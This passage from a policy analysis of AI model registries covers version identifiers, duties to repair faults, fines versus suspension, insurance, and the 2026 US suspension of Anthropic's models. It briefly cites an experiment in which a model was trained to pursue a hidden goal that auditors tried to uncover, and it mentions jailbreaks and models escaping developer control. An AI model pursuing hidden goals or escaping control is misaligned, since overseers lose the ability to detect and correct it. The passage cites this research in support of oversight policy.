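Officials can apply rules about versions without investigating, but only if registrants report honestly. If a registry used the EU's approach, one entry would cover all of Lab's updates, so an official who looked up the model might not know which version a customer was using. Giving each hash its own entry would identify the version, but the official might have to search through hundreds of nearly identical entries.

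A registry could combine these methods by having Lab keep one permanent number for the model and add a hash for each version. Buyer would register its modified copy under a new number and name Lab's model as the parent. If Lab later discovered a fault, officials could find Buyer's version without a technical test. They could use fingerprints to check a sample of the declarations, and a false declaration would be evidence against the company that made it.

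### Repairing a fault and stopping its use

The main argument for continuing to bind Lab is that only the original developer can fix a fault. Lab has the training data, the code and the records of its earlier tests, while Buyer may have only the model's weights. If Lab repairs the model, it can offer the correction to everyone who has a copy.

Anyone with the weights can try to fine-tune a fault away, so this argument is too strong if it means that nobody else can repair anything. Sometimes Buyer will have caused the fault. The European Commission transfers some duties to companies that make very large modifications because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how these will change the risk.

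An experiment at Anthropic gives some indication of what an outsider needs to find a fault in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Operator is in the fourth team's position, and Buyer is somewhere in between, with the weights but not the training data. The experiment did not test whether the teams could repair the problem.

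The main argument for binding whoever runs the model is that Lab can't switch off a copy held by someone else, such as Buyer's copy or a published or stolen one. But when the model runs on Lab's own servers, Lab can stop it for all customers at once, while Operator can stop only its own agents. The power to stop a model mostly belongs to whoever controls the weights, who may be neither its developer nor the person giving it instructions.

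Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by dividing the work. When an aircraft type has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer usually designs the repair, and the FAA can order it through an airworthiness directive. Anyone who then flies an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law, even if the defect was entirely the manufacturer's fault. The aircraft register helps the FAA tell owners about the directive.

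An AI registry could divide duties in the same way. Labs would report faults and offer corrections, while companies that hold copies would have to install the corrections or stop using the model. Officials would need contact details for those companies, so the registry would have to list them as well as developers. It could leave out people who run a small model on a laptop and concentrate on companies that offer a large one to the public.

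To help legislators decide how to divide these duties, researchers could repeat the Anthropic experiment with teams that have the weights but no training data, and ask them to repair the fault as well as find it. If most teams succeed, the case for making Buyer responsible for its copy is stronger. If they fail, Lab needs to remain responsible for repairs however many times it has sold the model.

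Researchers could use records of real faults to check whether repairs reach the copies, by measuring how many companies install a developer's corrected weights within a month and how many keep using the old version. If hardly any install them, a duty on the developer alone will achieve little. Researchers could also test models for dangerous abilities before and after modifications of many sizes, to see whether a third of the original compute is a sensible threshold for transferring responsibility.

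## Penalties under each kind of registry

What a registry lists affects which penalties are available. When it lists companies, officials can fine or prosecute those that fail to register. A registry of models, chips or agents also lets them block or confiscate the item itself, which is often faster but can hurt people who did nothing wrong.

| Registry of | Penalties for people and companies | Action against the thing |
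|---|---|---|
| Developers | Fines, daily fines, a ban on developing or selling models, criminal charges for lying | None |
| Models | Fines on the developer and on customers who use an unregistered model | Suspension, after which nobody may lawfully use the model |
| Chips | Fines or criminal charges for sellers and owners | Seizure |
| Training runs | Fines on the developer and the host | An order to stop the run |
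| Agents | Fines on the operator | Revocation, after which other businesses should refuse to deal with the agent |

Revoking an agent's registration has very little effect on Operator if it can register a replacement within seconds, so officials would also need to stop Operator from registering new agents. Seizing chips is a much heavier penalty. At the prices in the Asterisk article, the 57,900 H100s that Lab needs would cost between about $580 million and $2.3 billion. But if the chips belong to Host, officials would be taking the property of a company that may not have known about the breach, and interrupting the work of any other customers using them.

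Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a large company that used an unregistered model could be fined a substantial percentage of its annual turnover for a serious violation. They would delay fines on customers until six to twelve months after the registry opens, so businesses have time to learn about the rule. American pharmacists already have a similar duty to check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner.

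### Fines in laws and bills

New York has two penalties that could apply to a company that never registers. DIGIT, the office that keeps the register, can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also collect the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required by the RAISE Act. That penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

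A company that doesn't file its disclosure statement could probably face both the daily fine for not registering and the general penalty for not transmitting a required document. The Act requires the statement, and a company transmits it to DIGIT by filing it. The daily fine also applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act, according to the New York State Senate's text of section 1428. A company's lawyers could reply that the Act uses "file" for this statement and "transmit" for other documents, and that the specific penalty for not registering should apply instead of the general one. No court has considered the question, and a state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how New York would enforce registration.

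The Act also doesn't specify how the state would enforce its ban on operating without registration. The attorney general might use an older law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to ask a court to stop a business that persistently acts illegally.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal register of large developers much like New York's, but with a fine ten times as high, at $10,000 a day. As in New York's Act, the fine overlaps with a general penalty. The bill's general penalty is up to $1 million for any breach of the section that contains the registration rules, and each day counts as a separate violation. Unlike New York's Act, the bill does not describe the daily registration fine as an addition to other penalties, so a court might decide that an unregistered company owes only the $10,000 a day.

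California has no register of frontier developers. Under its SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to publish a safety framework, follow it or report an incident.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines cover failure to notify the Commission that a model has passed the threshold for systemic risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 99 sets the same maximum for a company that fails to register such a system, except that a small company faces the lower of the two amounts.

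China's fines are much smaller. Under Article 31 of its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider that does not file usually gets a warning and a deadline. If it ignores them, or the case is serious, officials can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and order it to stop updating its service. The 2023 rules on generative AI allow officials to suspend the service. A large Chinese company could lose far more from a suspension than from the fine.

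### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when it expects to gain more than the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. If a breach is worth $1 million and the chance of punishment is one in five, a penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter it.

The table applies this sum to a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion that breaks a rule for 100 days and has a one in five chance of paying the maximum penalty.

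| Rule | Maximum penalty | Expected cost of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York, daily fine for not registering | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| New York, first violation in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million | $200,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, daily fine for not registering | $1 million | $200,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, other breaches of its transparency rules | $100 million | $20 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | $300 million | $60 million |

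If an honest report about a dangerous model would delay its release and cost the developer $50 million, hiding the danger would save it money under the American rules in the table but not under the EU's. A real company would also worry about lawsuits and its reputation, so its incentive to hide the danger would be weaker than these figures suggest, but a $1 million fine would have little effect on its decision.

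Failing to register is a different case, because a developer gains so little from it. A year of New York's daily fine comes to $365,000, or 0.073 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which a frontier developer has to register. That is trivial for a company of that size, but probably far more than the cost of filling in a short form. The state also knows who the leading developers are, so it would almost certainly notice if one failed to register. A low fine can therefore be enough to get OpenAI or Anthropic to register.

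A fine of $1,000 a day may not be enough to deter a company that wants to hide its owners. New York charges that amount for failing to correct false information, but the Act doesn't specify whether the days run from the false filing or from its discovery. If they run from discovery, a company could lie for years and avoid most of the penalty by correcting the form as soon as somebody noticed.

McKernon and colleagues argue that fixed fines are hard to set because developers range from small academic teams to very rich companies. They prefer to fine developers a percentage of turnover, with daily fines as an alternative. Large penalties have precedents in other industries. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which McKernon and colleagues calculate was 4.6 percent of its turnover. Meta's Irish subsidiary was fined €1.2 billion in 2023, about 2 percent of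 turnover, for breaking data-protection rules.

The EU's rule combines both methods by setting the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €30 million could lose half a year's income. The fixed amount keeps a company with high ambitions and few sales from accepting a 3 percent fine as a small price for breaking the rules.

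Raising the chance of detection can deter violations as effectively as raising the fine, which is the main attraction of requiring buyers to check that a model is registered. If a developer has 200 business customers and each has an independent 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting an unregistered model, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 percent. The requirement does not help detect a model that a developer uses only in-house, because that model has no buyers.

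### Companies that cannot pay

The sum also assumes that the company has enough money to pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what happens when it doesn't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that might cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, because part of any loss will fall on its victims. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, since it would be paying to cover losses it could otherwise escape.

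Suppose a start-up has $50 million in assets and a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. Better security would cost $8 million and reduce the chance to 1 percent. The public would gain $10 million on average, so the security is worth buying. But the start-up can never lose more than its $50 million, so its expected saving is only $500,000. If money is its only concern, it won't buy the security, and a larger fine would not change that.

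One remedy is to make a richer company liable as well. If the start-up rents its chips from Host and the law makes Host pay for whatever the start-up can't, Host has a reason to insist on the security or refuse the customer. A registry of chips would help victims find Host. But Host can see only how many chips a customer uses, not whether the model is dangerous, so it might turn away harmless customers or demand to inspect their work. Congress decided that companies leasing out aircraft should not be liable for crashes while someone else controls the plane, and Host could reasonably ask for the same protection. Host could also put its chips into a subsidiary with large debts and few other assets. Once the start-up has finished training, its model can run on a few chips that belong to somebody else.

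Compulsory insurance may work better. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would need to charge at least $20 million without the security and $10 million with it. The start-up would save $10 million in premiums by spending $8 million on the security. This works only if the insurer can check whether the security is in place, because otherwise it will charge the same price regardless. A registry could require proof of insurance, and officials could compare it with insurers' records, as Britain does for cars.

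Insurers may not want to cover a kind of disaster that nobody has experienced, and some of the possible losses are too large for any company to cover. The United States has had a similar problem with nuclear power since the 1950s. Operators of large reactors must buy private insurance, and must also contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. AI developers could form a similar pool, with the registry as its list of members.

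New York's penalties largely avoid the problem of unpaid fines, because the attorney general can seek them only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of those can afford $3 million. But the Act doesn't give victims a right to sue, so after a disaster they will have to rely on other laws, and a small developer may have no money left to compensate them.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

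Governments have hardly begun to issue fines for failing to register an AI model, but one has already forced a company to withdraw models that were in use. In June 2026 Anthropic's most advanced models were Claude Mythos 5, which a limited group of organisations could use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model for the general public with more safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

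Anthropic cut off all its users because it could not reliably tell which ones were foreign. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had a strong reason to be cautious, since a wilful breach of American export law can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety controls. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning came from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses it was shown were minor and already known, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could give people the same help. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the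 company's claim that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it had some support. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive, thought the information was far more useful to people defending computer systems than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension did little for safety, because an attacker could switch to one of them.

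The government gave two legal grounds. The first was the Commerce Department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

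Both grounds were open to challenge. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

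Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that officials acted through a private letter rather than a public rule, so outsiders could not comment on it or be sure what it covered. He warns that a series of such decisions can become a policy that no one debated.

Much of the harm fell on customers. Anthropic said it was having to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose service even if all their staff were American. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic's other models stayed online, which must have limited the harm to customers who could switch to them.

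Some customers may not have known that they were using a suspended model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to search their software for any other names the models went by, and for settings that automatically sent work to them. A registry with a unique identifier for each version would have made this search much easier.

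The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for selected partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Certain American organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, could then use it again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, because officials had approved its users. In all, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

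The order worked quickly because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. But it was not a penalty for breaking a registration rule, so it is not direct evidence that the threat of suspension would make developers register.

### Suspension powers before Congress

Several bills would give the government a clearer power to suspend models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

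The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. It would last up to 45 days, and the developer would get a chance to respond or fix the problem first unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

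Under the bill, an order suspending a model would also apply to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's weights or answers, unless the order provided otherwise. Rival's small model could be covered if Rival trained it after the order, even though it would probably be too small for most registries of models.

A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company in Anthropic's position might therefore lose its best model for 45 days before a judge could hear its non-constitutional objections, more than twice as long as the suspension in June.

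The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms this intention. The procedure might not have prevented the June letter, because the letter relied on the danger from foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is a different ground. Anthropic could answer that the real worry was cyberattacks, which the bill covers.

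Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico described in October, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the risk would have to exceed the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

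The main difference is when a judge gets involved. Anthropic's version would better protect developers and their customers against a mistake or a political grudge, and the company has recent reasons to want this. The FRONTIER Act would be quicker in a real emergency, but judges can act within hours when necessary, so requiring their approval need not cause a long delay if officials have their evidence ready.

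Other proposals are less detailed or leave more to officials. Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described their talks in September. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action and would require developers to be able to shut their models down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

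These powers all apply only to dangerous models, whether or not the developer has registered them. An older bill comes closer to suspending a model for missing paperwork. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would prohibit the release of any covered model, including an open-source one, unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme and handed over its code, data or weights on request.

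### Choosing between fines and suspension

A rich company can treat New York's fines for serious violations as a business expense, which is the usual complaint about fines, but legislators can raise them. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $600 million if the fine were 3 percent of revenue. Fines can also hurt people who had no part in the breach, such as shareholders, but a company can usually pay one without interrupting service to its customers.

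A suspension is harder for a developer to absorb than a fine, and its cost grows with the model's popularity without anyone having to set the amount. But that popularity may also make officials reluctant to use it. Few politicians would switch off a service with hundreds of millions of users because its developer forgot to update an address, so the threat would not be very believable. The FAA rarely revokes an aircraft's registration, even though far fewer people depend on any one plane.

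It therefore makes sense to use fines for late or inaccurate registration, and to reserve immediate suspension for danger. If a developer still refuses to register after months of fines, officials could suspend its model, but give customers 60 or 90 days to move to another one, since a missing form is not an emergency. Officials could also begin by banning sales to new customers, which would hurt the developer without disrupting existing customers.

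This arrangement would work badly for an in-house model, which has no customers to lose, and for published weights, which officials can't recall. The best threats against the developer of an in-house model are probably large fines and prosecuting executives who lie. For published weights, fining businesses that keep using the model may be more effective than any action officials can take against the developer.

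### Evidence on what makes people register

Nobody has measured which penalties persuade AI developers to register. McKernon and colleagues expect restrictions on customers to work better than fines on developers, but they base this on parallels with industries such as banking and medicine and don't compare registration rates.

The number of AI applications registered in China more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, during the campaign against unfiled products. The campaign and the app stores' checks may have contributed, but the total number of AI applications was probably growing quickly too, and officials don't publish how many remain unregistered.

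Better evidence comes from an experiment in Austria, where households with a television had to register and pay a licence fee. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler, 2013) reports the effects of sending different letters to people who might be evading the fee. Any letter made people considerably more likely to comply. A letter stressing the high risk of detection worked better still, while an appeal to fairness added nothing. This supports spending money on finding unregistered developers before raising the fines, although a company with a legal department may react differently from a household.

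Britain's register of foreign companies that own land would be more useful than New York's register for studying whether fines alone get companies to register. New York's will have only about ten companies on it, all facing the same penalties. In Britain, a foreign company that fails to register can be fined and generally can't sell or mortgage its land. Researchers could compare owners who were planning to sell with similar owners who weren't. Both groups faced the same fines, but the ban on sales mattered immediately only to those planning to sell. If they registered much sooner, that would favour blocking the use of unregistered AI models. If both groups registered at about the same rate, a legislature could rely on fines, and customers could keep using the models.
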